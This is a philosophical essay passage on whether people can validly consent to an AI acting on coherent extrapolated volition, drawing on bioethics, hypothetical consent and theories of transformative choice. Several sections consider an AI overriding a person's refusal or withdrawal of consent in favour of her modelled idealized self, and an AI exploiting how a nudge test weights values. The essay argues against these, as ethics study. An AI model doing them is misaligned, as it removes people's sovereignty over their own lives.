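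Kious and colleagues argue that valid consent requires neither full understanding nor ideal rationality. Doctors should disclose what a reasonable person would need to know to decide, and no reasonable person expects to know exactly how a treatment will feel or affect her values. A patient may even consent without having decisive reasons for either option. They call such a choice arational rather than irrational, because it doesn't go against the reasons she has.

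Kious and colleagues illustrate unavoidable ignorance with a case in which Dr Smith gives Mr Williams a new diabetes drug after telling him everything she knows about it. Neither knows that a toxin has contaminated the entire supply. Mr Williams would have refused the drug had he known, but they hold that his consent is still valid because Dr Smith did everything she reasonably could. This is plausible only because she had no reason to suspect the toxin. Psychedelic therapists, however, know that the treatment might change a patient's values, so they have to warn the patient. *From the Director*, a post by the research-ethics organization PRIM&R, notes that bioethicists disagree about whether a research participant's lack of comprehension invalidates consent.

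Kious and colleagues also deny that patients must abandon their present values to choose a treatment that might change those values. Patients can use their present values to judge the possible changes, much as Yudkowsky wants an extrapolation to do. One of the three authors doesn't want to take psychedelics because they like their current values and expect the drugs to promote others. This is a good reason to refuse, even though the author can't know what the experience would be like. The nurse could refuse a treatment that threatened her faith for the same reason.

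This reply answers the claim that transformative treatments make valid consent impossible. It is compatible with Jacobs's view that doctors should help patients think about how they might change. Kious and colleagues themselves recommend warning patients that their values may change and that the experience may be disappointing or horrible. They add that too much speculation about what will happen might influence the experience.

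### What retreat participants reported

Neitzke-Spruill, Beit and colleagues (2024), in *A Transformative Trip?*, interviewed 26 people who had attended psychedelic retreats, where they mainly took psilocybin or ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew. The researchers judged that 20 of them had gained knowledge or insights that seemed unavailable to them without the drug. All but one reported some change in their identity, values, beliefs, desires or behaviour. Half said their values had changed, and 16 called the experience transformative. Even so, 21 said they had enough information and felt able to make an informed decision. They had learned about psychedelics from scientific studies, podcasts, documentaries and the people who ran the retreats.

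One woman had two bad trips during a three-day ayahuasca retreat. Her anxiety subsided, but she became more confrontational and, in her words, "cold-hearted", which she disliked. She still thought her research had prepared her to decide. Her report is especially useful because she wasn't simply approving of a change she had come to like. But it also casts doubt on how voluntary her choice was, since she took a second dose partly because the retreat leader was adamant that she should "go deeper".

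The interviews suggest that people can undergo large changes and still regard the original decision as informed. But the researchers defined personal change broadly enough to include a single new habit, and seven participants reported only one type of change. Half the participants had attended at least two retreats, so some may have been thinking of decisions they made after learning what psychedelics were like. Most wanted to develop personally, unlike a patient who wants only to stop smoking. The researchers recruited participants through retreat organizations, a mailing list and personal contacts, so people with bad experiences may have been less likely to take part.

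People can also feel informed when they aren't. Jacobs mentions that some clinical trial patients believe the trial is meant to serve their own medical interests, when its purpose is to produce scientific data. Neitzke-Spruill and colleagues argue that a person's own assessment of her decision is more relevant to informed consent than whether the decision was rational in Paul's sense. That assessment is relevant, but researchers would also need to check what participants had understood before they took the drug.

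### Consenting to become the idealized self

The operators might ask the nurse to consent to being changed into someone who had studied for three centuries. They might instead ask her to stay as she is and let the AI obey a model of that person. She could agree to either without agreeing to the other. She might welcome centuries of study, even at some risk to her faith, but not want a model of her future self to run her life today. Or she might let a model plan her shifts but refuse to become the person it represents.

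Being changed would be much like a medical treatment. By Kious and colleagues' standard, her inability to imagine the result wouldn't by itself invalidate her consent. The operators would have to tell her that she might lose her faith or come to hold a stricter one, and that nobody knows which is more likely.

But unlike someone considering psychedelic therapy, she would have no former patients to ask. Villiger reports that Paul accepts scientific evidence in place of imagination if it shows very accurately how good or bad an outcome will be, as it does for someone deciding to refuse heroin. No study could yet provide such evidence about three centuries of learning.

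The first people to take a new drug have no earlier patients to consult either, and we don't usually think this invalidates their consent. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon reply that researchers can at least name the risks of a drug trial, such as nausea or death, even if they don't know how likely each is. The operators could also name some risks, including loneliness and contempt for ordinary life, but they would have little reason to think they had listed the most important ones. In another of Jacobs's examples, someone pays $20 to roll a die with an unknown number of sides and gets a surprise if it lands on 1. A person can autonomously agree to that gamble, but doctors wouldn't accept so little understanding from a patient.

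The nurse also couldn't count on being able to stop. Villiger notes that psychotherapy usually changes people slowly, whereas psychedelic therapy can change them fast. A psychotherapy patient can see how she is changing and decide whether to continue. The operators could give the nurse a similar chance by letting her pause after every ten years of study. But Saks and Golshan, whom Jacobs quotes, compare psychoanalysis to a religious conversion, after which a person may no longer want to go back. If the nurse lost her faith in the first decade, she would be deciding as a sceptic whether to begin the second.

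### Consenting to obey a model

If the AI only consults a model, the nurse needs to know what the AI may do, who can stop it and how reliable the model is. She can understand this without imagining three centuries of study, so the transformation argument has much less force here.

Her consent might not cover what the AI does. Permission to rearrange her shifts is fairly definite, but if she lets the AI do whatever her later self would want, she can't tell whether she has agreed to a different rota, a transfer or an end to her nursing career. The surgeon who finds an infected appendix may have excellent reasons to remove it, but still lacks permission. Similarly, the AI would need the nurse's specific consent to transfer her to an office. The operators would also have to warn her that a year away from the dying might itself transform her.

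In one respect, she would be better able to withdraw than a patient who had taken psilocybin. Modelling her wouldn't alter her values, so she could reconsider the next day with the same values she had when she signed the form. But the AI's actions might be harder to undo. If she withdrew after six months in the office, she might get her job back, but the patients she would have sat with might have died by then.

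Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) raises a more basic problem, because the wishes of a person's idealized self can outweigh her refusal. If that self wants the AI to ignore her withdrawal of consent, she cannot effectively withdraw. If her refusal always prevails, the AI's model of that self can only inform her decisions.

Doctors don't override competent patients in this way. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon discuss a proposed "outcome standard", under which a patient counts as competent only if she chooses what a reasonable person would choose. They reject it because it doesn't respect people's right to make their own decisions. Letting the nurse's idealized self overrule her would be similar, with that self as the reasonable person. The standard is usually poor partly because doctors can't know a patient's preferences well enough to apply it. A perfect model of the nurse's preferences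 might solve that problem, but it wouldn't justify taking away her right to make an unwise choice.

Appointing a proxy doesn't quite explain it either. If the nurse authorizes her sister to make medical decisions for her, the sister ordinarily takes over only when the nurse can't decide. The model would represent the nurse even while she was competent and disagreed with it. Neighbours who appoint an arbitrator also bind themselves in advance, but only over a single boundary dispute. The nurse would be giving the AI authority over every part of her life, perhaps until she died.

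### Effects on other people

Even valid consent from the nurse would cover only what the AI did to her. Other people affected by the change wouldn't necessarily have to consent too. Nurses resign without asking their patients, and a transfer might need no more agreement than a resignation. But if her later self wanted the AI to stop other nurses from performing the procedures she refuses, her consent couldn't authorize that, because she has no right to decide which treatments her colleagues may provide or patients may accept.

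CEV would affect everyone. If 99.9 percent of eight billion people consented to it, eight million would not have, and the others couldn't waive those people's rights for them. Small children couldn't consent, nor could people not yet born. Acting without unanimous consent can still be legitimate, as when governments tax people who voted against them. But the operators would need some other justification for acting on behalf of those who hadn't consented, such as ratification by living people or an argument that the others would have consented under suitable conditions.

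## Hypothetical consent and approval after the change

Defenders of CEV might argue that people who can't or won't consent to it would consent if they were idealized, or that they will be glad once they see the results. A good enough model of the nurse could support either claim without anyone asking her, so the operators would have a motive to accept these arguments.

### Consent that nobody gave

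When an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion, doctors give it on the grounds that she would have consented if she were awake. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, adds the case of a walker about to step onto an unsafe bridge. A bystander who doesn't speak his language grabs him. The walker objects, but he would have stopped if he had known the bridge was unsafe, and that seems to matter morally.

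Ronald Dworkin made the classic objection in his reply to John Rawls's theory of justice, arguing that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a pale one. The same seems true of consent, because consenting is using a power, and a power has no effect unless someone uses it. Enoch compares hypothetical consent to hypothetical water, which doesn't help a thirsty person.

Another objection is that hypothetical consent has no work to do. Enoch sets it out in three premises:

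1. The doctor may give the transfusion because the patient would have consented.
2. The patient would have consented because of her own reasons, such as wanting to go on living.
3. If A holds because of B, and B holds because of C, then A holds because of C.

So the doctor is permitted to give the transfusion because the patient wants to go on living. Her hypothetical consent then seems to be a by-product of the reasons that justify the treatment.

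Enoch accepts this chain of reasons but denies that it makes her consent irrelevant. If several molecular structures would make a substance dissolve in water, the fact that it dissolves may explain a biological fact better than its particular structure does. Similarly, the patient might have consented because she feared death, trusted doctors or wanted to finish a philosophy paper, and the doctor doesn't need to know which. Enoch admits that this reply is weaker if we ask what someone would have agreed to had she been *rational*, because that is already asking what she had good reason to agree to. CEV mixes both sorts of condition. Telling Fred which box holds the diamond is like telling the walker about the bridge, but asking what he would want after growing wiser is partly asking what it would be wise to want.

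### What consent protects

Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can replace actual consent only if it serves the same purpose. He thinks consent protects two values, both of which people call autonomy. One is nonalienation, or living in line with one's deep commitments. The other is sovereignty, or having the final say over decisions that are one's own to make.

He illustrates sovereignty with a dinner at which his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt. None of his deep commitments depends on salt, but the decision is his, and what he would have decided in other circumstances doesn't matter. Sovereignty may still leave room for small corrections. If a composer has clearly made a slip in a score, correcting it may respect her authority over the piece, but not if she insists that the note is right.

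Enoch shows that nonalienation is different by comparing two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if awake. One is a man who is terrified of needles and wishes he weren't. The other is a woman whose Christian Science faith, as Enoch describes it, forbids transfusions. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the man. He is unsure whether they may treat the woman, but he is confident that treating her is at least more troubling.

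Enoch stipulates that both patients would drop their objections if they were rational, and that the woman may even be happy with the transfusion when she wakes. The two cases still seem different to him, and he attributes the difference to how deep each objection goes. The woman wants to refuse, wants to be someone who refuses, and understands herself partly through that refusal. The man would be glad to lose his fear. Treating her against her commitment would be an assault on her self, while treating him would only frustrate a wish he doesn't identify with. Enoch acknowledges that this account rests on intuitions about a handful of cases, but it explains them better than the alternatives he considers.

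### The nurse, asleep and away

Suppose the nurse is asleep at home with her phone off when a patient she has looked after all year starts dying, a week earlier than expected. The AI could ask the nurse's sister to knock on her door. A version of the nurse who knew about the patient would agree at once to being woken, because she is committed to not letting people die alone. This idealization adds a fact without changing that commitment, so her hypothetical consent gives the AI a good reason to have her woken. If she comes to the door and says she is too exhausted to go, she has exercised her sovereignty and her decision is final.

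Suppose the AI has to complete the autumn rota while the nurse is on a silent retreat. Her idealized self has lost its faith and would agree to her taking part in the procedures she refuses. It would agree only because the idealization has removed the commitment that hypothetical consent was supposed to protect. The Christian Scientist would also agree to treatment if reasoning well had ended her faith, but on Enoch's account treating her would still be an assault. The AI should therefore not assign the nurse to those procedures.

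Sarah Moss suggested a harder case to Enoch, in which the Christian Scientist would have lost his faith if he had been awake. Enoch isn't sure what to say, but suggests that the man's commitment may resemble a masked disposition. A glass wrapped in padding is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if dropped. The nurse's faith could likewise be a real and deep commitment now, even if three centuries of study would end it.

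The answer might change if she cared about the truth even more than about her religion. Her sceptical self's agreement would then come partly from a commitment she already has. That would give the AI some reason to raise the question with her when she returned, but wouldn't let it answer for her.

Sovereignty matters most when someone proposes to govern other people. Enoch writes that a dictatorship in line with everyone's deep commitments would still be a dictatorship if nobody had a say. He concludes that hypothetical consent can't make political authority legitimate, though he allows that an arrangement's fit with people's commitments would count in its favour. This is a serious problem for using hypothetical consent to justify running CEV over people's refusals. Even people who would have said yes may have a complaint. Enoch mentions Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would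 gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking.

Neither value gives much support to appeals to a newborn's hypothetical consent, because a baby can't yet make decisions and has no deep commitments for an idealization to serve. We could only ask what she would agree to after acquiring some commitments, and the answer would depend on which ones she acquired.

### When future gladness is a good reason

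People often rely on the other substitute, approval after the change, in everyday decisions. A philosopher who can't decide whether to work on a paper or go to a film may choose to work because she expects to be glad tomorrow that she did. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, thinks this is good reasoning, but compares it with the case of a fourteen-year-old girl who is considering having a baby. Harman thinks the girl should wait, even though she can predict just as confidently that she would love her child and be glad she had it.

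Some failures of this reasoning are easy to explain because the person's gladness is unreasonable or rests on an error. A drug might make someone delighted with choices that were ruining her, or an explorer might find misleading evidence that her expensive trip was worthwhile. But a young mother who is glad that her child exists isn't making a mistake, even if she accepts that her life would have gone better had she waited.

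Harman thinks the reasoning is tempting because we assume a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. On this principle, if a person reasonably expects that she will later reasonably prefer something, and that she won't then be in a worse position to know the facts or judge values, she should prefer it now. A parallel principle for beliefs is more plausible. The aim of belief is always truth, so a person can treat her better-informed later self as an expert. But what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves, and that changes. The girl doesn't yet love the child, so she lacks the reason that will make her later preference reasonable.

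This threatens the idea that people should treat their idealized selves as experts on what to want. An idealized self could know more than the nurse, judge values at least as well, and reasonably prefer its own life, yet give her no reason to prefer that life now. Harman reports Philip Pettit's objection that her cases refute the principle only for preferences based on love. She replies that once the general principle has failed, we have no reason to trust a restricted version. Her reply seems too quick, since love might be an exception. But she also mentions people who can't identify with who they would otherwise have been, and three centuries of study could easily have this effect on the nurse.

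If the girl waited, she would also be glad she did, because she would then love whichever child she had in her twenties. The reasoning supports both choices, so something is wrong with it, but this doesn't show what. We can't conclude that both choices are reasonable, because having the baby at fourteen would still be a mistake. Comparing how glad she would be after each choice doesn't help either, because people can be gladder about the worse choice. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely coping and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family worse off. She would be passionately glad if she had the child but only mildly glad if she didn't, because people rarely feel as strongly about having been prudent as they do about someone they love.

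Harman accepts some reasoning of this kind. The philosopher will be glad she worked because working was the better choice, so her future gladness is evidence that it was better. Such gladness isn't good evidence if it would be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, or come from a new attachment or an inability to identify with the person she would otherwise have become. The operators could cite the nurse's future approval only after ruling out these possibilities.

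### Approval built into the change

Ruling them out is difficult when the change being judged also produces the judge. Suppose the nurse thinks it equally likely that three centuries of study would improve her judgement and that they would merely change it. If they improved it, there is a 95 percent chance that her later self would approve. But people often approve of whoever they have become, so suppose the chance is 90 percent even if the study merely changed her. By Bayes's rule, learning that her later self approves should raise her probability of improvement from 0.5 to only

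(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

If only 20 percent of mere changes led to approval, the same report would raise the probability that the change was an improvement to about 0.83. The figures are invented, but they illustrate that approval is evidence of improvement only to the extent that it is more likely after an improvement than after other changes. A process that always made people approve of it would leave the probability at 0.5.

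Disapproval can be more informative than approval. With the original figures, if the nurse learned that her later self regretted the change, the probability of improvement would fall to about 0.33. A process that made regret impossible would therefore rule out the most useful report her later self could give.

Asking other people who have changed raises the same problem. Harman (2015) argues in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* that a woman can rationally decide about motherhood by relying on testimony. The paper also discusses the objection that parents' testimony is unreliable because it reflects their gladness that their own children exist. This doubt also applies to former believers who agree that losing their faith was an improvement, if the change itself made each of them approve.

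### Nudges that change the judge

Governments face a practical version of this problem when they nudge people, for example by listing healthy meals first on a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects would be better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2023) explains in *Nudging for changing selves* that this test is hypothetical. A nudge passes if the person would approve of it afterwards, given all the evidence, unlimited time to think and no irrational habits of thought. The test can also cover whether she would be glad that someone nudged her, which protects people who would rather make their own mistakes.

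Paul and Sunstein pointed out that a nudge can pass this test by changing the person's values. Pettigrew imagines preferring a life without children but being nudged by the government into adopting. He comes to love the child, so he approves of the nudge. Removing his biases and giving him more evidence wouldn't solve the problem, because his new preference needn't involve a bias or a factual error.

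Asking him both before and after would block this nudge, but not every bad one. Suppose he now values parenthood at 128 and childlessness at 120. If he adopts, everything will seem less worthwhile to him, and he will value parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. He prefers parenthood both before and after, yet he would be better off staying childless with a slight regret, provided the numbers are on a common scale. The case also counts against a cautious rule that Harman leaves open, under which a person should do something if she would be glad she did it and would regret not doing it.

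Pettigrew's solution is to apply the test before and after, using his weighted average of a person's values at different times. If he gives his present values three quarters of the weight, adopting in this example is worth

0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99,

which is less than 120, so the nudge is illegitimate. But suppose he now values parenthood at 8 and childlessness at 12, and would value parenthood at 128 if he adopted. Adopting is then worth 38, and the nudge becomes legitimate. This is surprising, because Pettigrew used a case like this to show that the original test is too permissive. He can reply that the new test respects the weight the person himself gives to his future. Even so, the nudge passes only because it makes him so enthusiastic. With these weights, it would have failed if he had come to value parenthood at less than 24. An AI could exploit this in the same way as it could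 exploit the weighted sum itself.

Pettigrew considers whether nudging people who haven't decided how much weight to give their later selves would violate their autonomy. He finds that on one popular view it wouldn't, because they would endorse their new aims on reflection. He still rejects such nudges, because he thinks a powerful government shouldn't shape its citizens' aims, unless there is strong evidence that they would have set the weights in favour of the nudge themselves. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch goes further and finds a tension with autonomy in even the best nudges. The worry about power applies at least as strongly to the AI envisaged in CEV, which would rearrange the lives of everyone on Earth.

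### Preferences that fit the circumstances

Philosophers have long studied approval that circumstances produce, using the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people form because of which options are open to them. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, describes a teenager who learns that she lacks the talent to be a composer and comes to prefer philosophy to the musical career she once wanted. He also describes a young woman in a highly conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs, and who prefers it that way.

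Enoch argues that preferences shaped by injustice are less than fully autonomous, even if the person endorses them. Pettigrew's *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (2024) explains why endorsement isn't enough, using the example of a gay man in a religious community that abhors his sexuality. He comes to prefer relationships with women, then to prefer being someone with that preference, and so on at every level. His attitudes agree because each has adapted in turn. If a sceptical self endorsed its scepticism at every level, that would be no better evidence of improvement than a self simply saying it was content.

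The same doubt applies to the nurse as she is today. If her parents punished every question about God, her wholehearted faith may be adaptive too, and its depth would no longer be enough to show that it deserves protection. Idealization might then free her from it, but only if the process that produced her later self was better than her upbringing.

Pettigrew thinks Enoch's appeal to injustice doesn't fully solve the problem. A self-reliant gay man might join an activist group only because he can't fight homophobia alone, then come to value collective action for its own sake. Oppression shaped this preference, but the preference seems fully his own. Pettigrew also imagines a society that trains women to be moderately altruistic and men moderately selfish, then gives both the roles they have learned to want. On Enoch's criterion, whether their preferences are troubling depends on whether the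 society is unjust, but that depends partly on whether their preferences are troubling. An AI that formed people's wishes and then satisfied them would raise the same difficulty.

In a more recent essay for the Blog of the APA, *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), Pettigrew looks instead at how a preference forms. In one example, Holt never wanted children but has one under unjust pressure from society and a partner. Looking after the child changes how Holt sees parenthood. Imaginative play, which once seemed dull, now seems a way to form a bond. Pettigrew holds that if Holt later agrees to have another child, this consent is fully effective because it comes from attending closely to what parenthood involves. By contrast, a person who becomes self-denying to escape punishment, or who has never come across any other way of thinking, has had much less chance to make up her own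 mind.

This gives the operators something to examine besides approval. The nurse's later self might lose her faith in one simulation after decades of praying, reading and sitting with the dying, and in another because her companions shun believers. Pettigrew's account gives us more reason to respect the wishes of the self who paid attention. But attention could also lead to a stricter faith, and whoever chooses what a simulated mind attends to strongly influences what it becomes. Holt's consent to a second child also doesn't excuse the pressure to have the first. Similarly, a later self with well-formed preferences might validly agree to another century of study without authorizing the three centuries that produced it.

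### Congratulating and praising

Being glad of a change is also different from thinking it was a sensible choice. In *Rationality in Retrospect*, Schroeder (2022) distinguishes a correct choice, which depends on the facts, from a rational one, which depends on the chooser's information. For example, Amy can keep one of three envelopes. The first contains $1,000. One of the other two contains $1,500 and the other is empty, but she doesn't know which is which. If the second holds the $1,500, taking it is the correct choice, but taking the first is the rational one. If she takes the second, Schroeder says, we should congratulate her on the result and blame her for the gamble.

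Schroeder argues that we look for the correct option before choosing and judge whether the choice was rational afterwards, although the reverse order seems more natural. A poker player who calls and loses can see that folding would have been correct, but she may still deserve praise for calling. Amy's case makes this view look odd, because she can work out in advance that the first envelope isn't the correct choice, yet she should still take it. So seeking the correct option can't mean refusing every option known to be second best.

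When the nurse's later self says it is glad, it is approving of how things turned out, by standards the change gave it. That doesn't show whether she was rational to agree, which depends on what the operators had told her and what she had reason to believe when she signed. Someone who had never been through the change could check that from the records. But even records showing that she decided rationally wouldn't show that the change was an improvement, just as the poker player's good reasoning doesn't show that she won.

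### Evidence of improvement

Whether anything could show this depends partly on where reasons come from. Heathwood's *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare* distinguishes two views. On the value-based view, people's reasons come from objective facts about value and never from their desires. On the desire-based view, reasons come only from desires. Hybrid views accept both sources.

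For a realist who holds the value-based view, the nurse improves if she comes to respond more accurately to what is valuable. We can then test her later self as we would a measuring instrument, on cases where we already know the answer. The operators could ask it whether a nurse may leave a patient in pain to finish her paperwork. If it saw nothing wrong with that, they would have evidence that the study had damaged its judgement, even if it approved of the change. They could also check its factual predictions, and compare selves that had studied with very different people.

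These tests are better at detecting corruption than at recognizing new insight, because they rely on moral judgements that people already accept, some of which may be wrong. Slave owners who used them might have rejected an idealized self for condemning slavery. Accurate predictions would help show that a self is right about the facts, but it could predict exactly how a grieving family would react and still not care. The realist can therefore say what improvement is, but may be unable to identify it when the later self's advice is most surprising.

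A subjectivist, who holds the desire-based view, can avoid some of this difficulty by using the nurse's present desires as the standard, including her desires about how to change. Before the change, she could write down that she would count greater patience with the dying as growth and indifference to them as decline. An indifferent later self would then fail her standard even if it was delighted with the result. This test doesn't require anyone to know objective facts about value, but it can't identify an improvement that her present desires give her no reason to want.

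Shemmer's *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* describes a division among subjectivists over whether only current desires are fundamental sources of reasons. If later desires can also be fundamental, the sceptical self's contentment may carry some weight in its own right. But if later desires always decided the matter, we would have to accept the heroin addict's recommendation.

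A subjectivist who counts both present and later desires needs a way to settle conflicts between them. Without one, there may be no fact about whether the sceptical or the strict self is the improved version of the nurse. She might then have to choose which selves to listen to, as Carlsmith suggests, because no further evidence could determine the answer.

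## Authorizing a process instead of a result

The nurse can't assess the selves that centuries of study might produce, but perhaps, like the neighbours who trust their arbitrator, she could decide that a certain way of changing is acceptable, wherever it leads. Her case is harder in one respect, because a process that changes her values also changes the person who has to live with the outcome, while a ruling about a boundary leaves the neighbours much as they were.

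The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes four accounts of how people can reasonably make such changes without knowing where they lead. All four concern people who change their own lives. If an AI computes the change instead, we also have to ask whether anyone other than the person being changed can do what each account requires.

### Choosing in order to find out

Paul thinks people can still rationally choose a transformative experience for the sake of *revelation*, the discovery of what the new life is like and who they will become by living it. Someone deciding whether to have a child would ask whether she wants to make that discovery. She can answer because the question is about a preference she has now, and a choice based on that preference would be authentically hers.

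In the earlier calculation, the familiar option was worth 2 and the new one 0.6 × (3 + *s*), where *s* was its unknown subjective value. Suppose the chooser values the discovery at 4. If she counts it in place of *s*, the new option is worth

0.6 × (3 + 4) = 4.2,

and she should take it. But she would still have to live the life she discovered. If we add *s* back in, the familiar option is better whenever *s* is below about −3.7, and on Paul's view she can't rule that out. So her own objection to relying on other known values applies to the value of discovery too.

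The encyclopedia raises two further objections. The first is that a person who had a child mainly to find out what parenthood was like would show too little concern for the child. Paul might reply that this is a moral complaint, which applies equally to having a child out of self-interest. The second objection is harder to answer. Revelation gives people a reason to choose a new life over a familiar one, but it doesn't help them choose between two new lives. The nurse would learn something she can't now imagine from either scepticism or a stricter faith, so a wish to discover gives her no reason to prefer one of them. People would also discover something by losing a leg, but few want to, so the prospect of discovery doesn't always make a new experience attractive.

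Nobody can make this discovery on another person's behalf. The nurse would find out who she became if she lived through three centuries of study, but if an AI only models those centuries, she gets a report. She may be very curious about the report, but her curiosity is a reason for her to read it, not for the AI to rearrange her shifts. Revelation might therefore justify deciding to become an idealized self, but it gives almost no support to CEV, which only consults such a self.

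### Acting on a value one only half grasps

Agnes Callard thinks people who choose large changes are often guided by more than curiosity. Someone who wants to appreciate wine doesn't yet know what she is trying to taste, but she has a vague sense that there is something worth tasting. Callard calls this *aspiration*, and calls the aspirant's reasons *proleptic* because they anticipate a value the aspirant doesn't yet have.

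Suppose the nurse notices how an elderly nun sits in silence with the dying. She senses that the nun understands something she doesn't, so she begins to sit in silence for ten minutes after each shift. At first she is bored. Part of her reason for continuing is that she admires the nun, which already makes sense to her. The other part is whatever the nun sees in silence, which the nurse will fully understand only if she succeeds.

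Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, defends this picture against a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson:

1. If a person's new value follows from values she already has, she is only working out what she was committed to all along, and hasn't created anything new in herself.
2. If it doesn't follow from them, its arrival is something that happens to her, and she hasn't brought it about.
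3. So nobody can give herself a really new value.

A person who joins a gym to be healthy fits the first premise. She may come to enjoy exercise, but her existing concern for health justified the whole project. Approving of a new value also isn't enough to make someone hold it. A feminist may conclude that she ought to care about political activism and still not care about it.

Callard's solution is that in aspiration the later self sets the standard and the earlier self tries to understand it and live up to it, whereas most theories let the earlier self set the standard. When the nurse fidgets through her ten minutes, she is failing by the nun's standard, which she can only partly see. Her existing desires can explain why she sits down, so the future doesn't have to cause the present. The value she is trying to acquire determines whether she is doing it well.

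This helps CEV by giving a later self authority over the present one, but only when the person is trying to become that later self. The nurse isn't trying to become a sceptic or a stricter believer, and she doesn't even partly understand what becoming either would teach her. Fred already wants to outgrow his hatred, so a Fred without it could set a standard for him.

A serious difficulty is that a partial grasp of a value feels much the same whether or not anything valuable is there. A recruit to a cult may also sense that the leader understands something important. If the leader tells her that boredom and doubt show how far she has to go, she will treat every reason to leave as a failure to live up to the person she hopes to be. She may eventually become that person and be glad of it, so the later self's authority doesn't protect her. An aspirant can get some protection by keeping most of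 her other values and some friends outside the group.

Callard says that parents, teachers and lovers can help someone acquire values but can't acquire them for her, because the change is her own only if she takes part in it. Lang's *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025) applies this to AI advisors tailored to individual users and concludes that nobody can delegate the act of aspiring. If so, a machine that computes the end point leaves out the nurse's participation, which would have made the change her own.

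A defender of CEV could reply that the simulated nurse does the work, since she spends three centuries struggling with her books. But that struggle belongs to the simulation, if it belongs to anyone, and Yudkowsky hopes that the model won't be conscious. A woman whose twin has practised the violin for years still can't play it. The real nurse would have to do the sitting herself, though she might learn from the model that people like her usually stop being bored after three months, or that the nun's silence owes more to grief than to prayer.

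### Committing by an act of will

On Callard's account, an aspirant slowly comes to understand a value. The philosopher Ruth Chang is more interested in changes that people make by choosing. Chang distinguishes choosing an experience that later transforms a person from making a choice that itself transforms her. A choice can itself transform a person when her existing reasons don't settle what she should do.

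In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) describes someone choosing between medicine, which would let her help others, and philosophy, which would let her pursue the truth. Neither career is better for her, but they aren't equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for doctors would settle the matter, and it doesn't. In Chang's terms, the careers are *on a par*. She can drift into one of them or commit to it by putting her will behind one of its features, such as taking responsibility for other people's health. Committing to medicine in this way gives her a further reason to become a doctor and makes her someone for whom medicine is the right choice.

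Critics of such views doubt that willing something can produce a reason to do it. If a person could give herself a reason to count blades of grass just by deciding to, reasons would be too easy to come by. Chang avoids the silliest cases by limiting this power to choices that other reasons leave open. According to the encyclopedia, she also prefers to say that the will strengthens a reason the person already has, whereas Korsgaard thinks it can create one from nothing.

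That limit makes commitment hard to use in the cases where Paul's problem is worst. A person has to know roughly how good two options are to know that they are on a par. Villiger therefore treats transformative choices separately, as cases where people don't know the options' values. The nurse knows the ward and could learn a lot about the office, so she might be able to commit to one of them. But she can't tell whether three more centuries of study would be on a par with her present life, far better or far worse.

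Villiger also considers whether an AI can help people commit. Someone who is content to drift can let a chatbot choose, just as she could toss a coin. Someone who wants to commit can discuss her options with it and may find a reason she hadn't considered. Villiger thinks that if she recognizes the reason as a good one and adopts it, it becomes hers, even if the chatbot suggested it. But if she simply does what the chatbot recommends, she hasn't committed to anything.

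An AI that learns from behaviour may not distinguish commitments from preferences. If a person who could equally well play tennis or football commits to tennis, she will choose tennis every week, just as she would if she had always preferred it. A model of the nurse might likewise treat her years on the ward as evidence of a preference. It could then predict what she would "prefer" in a new case where her reasons didn't settle the choice and she would have had to make up her mind. Lang quotes a similar objection from the philosopher Matthieu Queloz, that a personalized model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". Even an accurate prediction that she would commit to something isn't a commitment, just as a prediction that she would promise something isn't a promise.

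### Small steps

Ullmann-Margalit, who thought that big decisions can't be assessed rationally, suggested that people try to act *reasonably* instead. Big decisions are dangerous because they break sharply with a person's past and can't be undone. People can reduce both dangers by moving gradually and keeping a way out. A couple considering marriage can live together first. On this advice, the nurse might work one day a week in the office before accepting a transfer.

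Each step may be small enough to imagine and assess, even if the whole change isn't. But a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result the person would never have agreed to. Marriages sometimes fail this way, when two people change a little each year and eventually find they have nothing in common.

Suppose we place the nurse on a scale from 0, her present faith, to 100, complete indifference to religion. Today she would refuse any change that took her past 10. But wherever she is on the scale, she regards a move of 2 points as trivial. After 50 such moves, each of which she approved when she made it, she reaches 100. If each move also needs the approval of the nurse as she is today, she stops after five. A compromise would be to forbid her to move more than 10 points in any ten steps. She would then move about half as fast on average, but she would still reach 100.

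The first two rules are versions of what Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. An AI advisor can "chase the horizon" by accepting whatever its user now values, or "drop anchor" by holding her to the values she started with. Lang imagines an advisor that keeps two models, one of the user as she is and one of the person she wants to be, and tries to help her close the gap. A lapsed vegetarian asks the advisor whether to eat the meat a generous host has offered her. When it mentions her vegetarian ideals, she says she doesn't hold them. The advisor's model of who she wants to be may always have been wrong, she may have changed her mind, or she may be hungry and making excuses.

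Lang thinks the advisor should ask her what has changed, tell her why it is sceptical, and hold her to a higher standard of proof if the change is abrupt, large and poorly explained, rather than obey or overrule her. This is sensible in the vegetarian's case. But a person who moves 2 points at a time never makes an abrupt or large change, so a standard designed to catch excuses would miss gradual drift. To catch it, the advisor would also have to compare her with who she was years ago and show her the difference.

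An AI could help the nurse move in small steps. It could decide how long a trial should last and make sure her old job stayed open. But the steps protect her only because she decides after each one whether to go on. If a model simulates all the steps and reports the result, she loses that protection because she has to accept or refuse the whole change at once.

### Changes that nobody notices

Stopping to reconsider also helps only if the person can tell that she has changed. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, argue that people who use AI to support their decisions may pick up new values without noticing. They propose that, at a minimum, a change of values is authentic only if the person can in principle become aware of it. Otherwise she can't judge whether it fits her practical identity.

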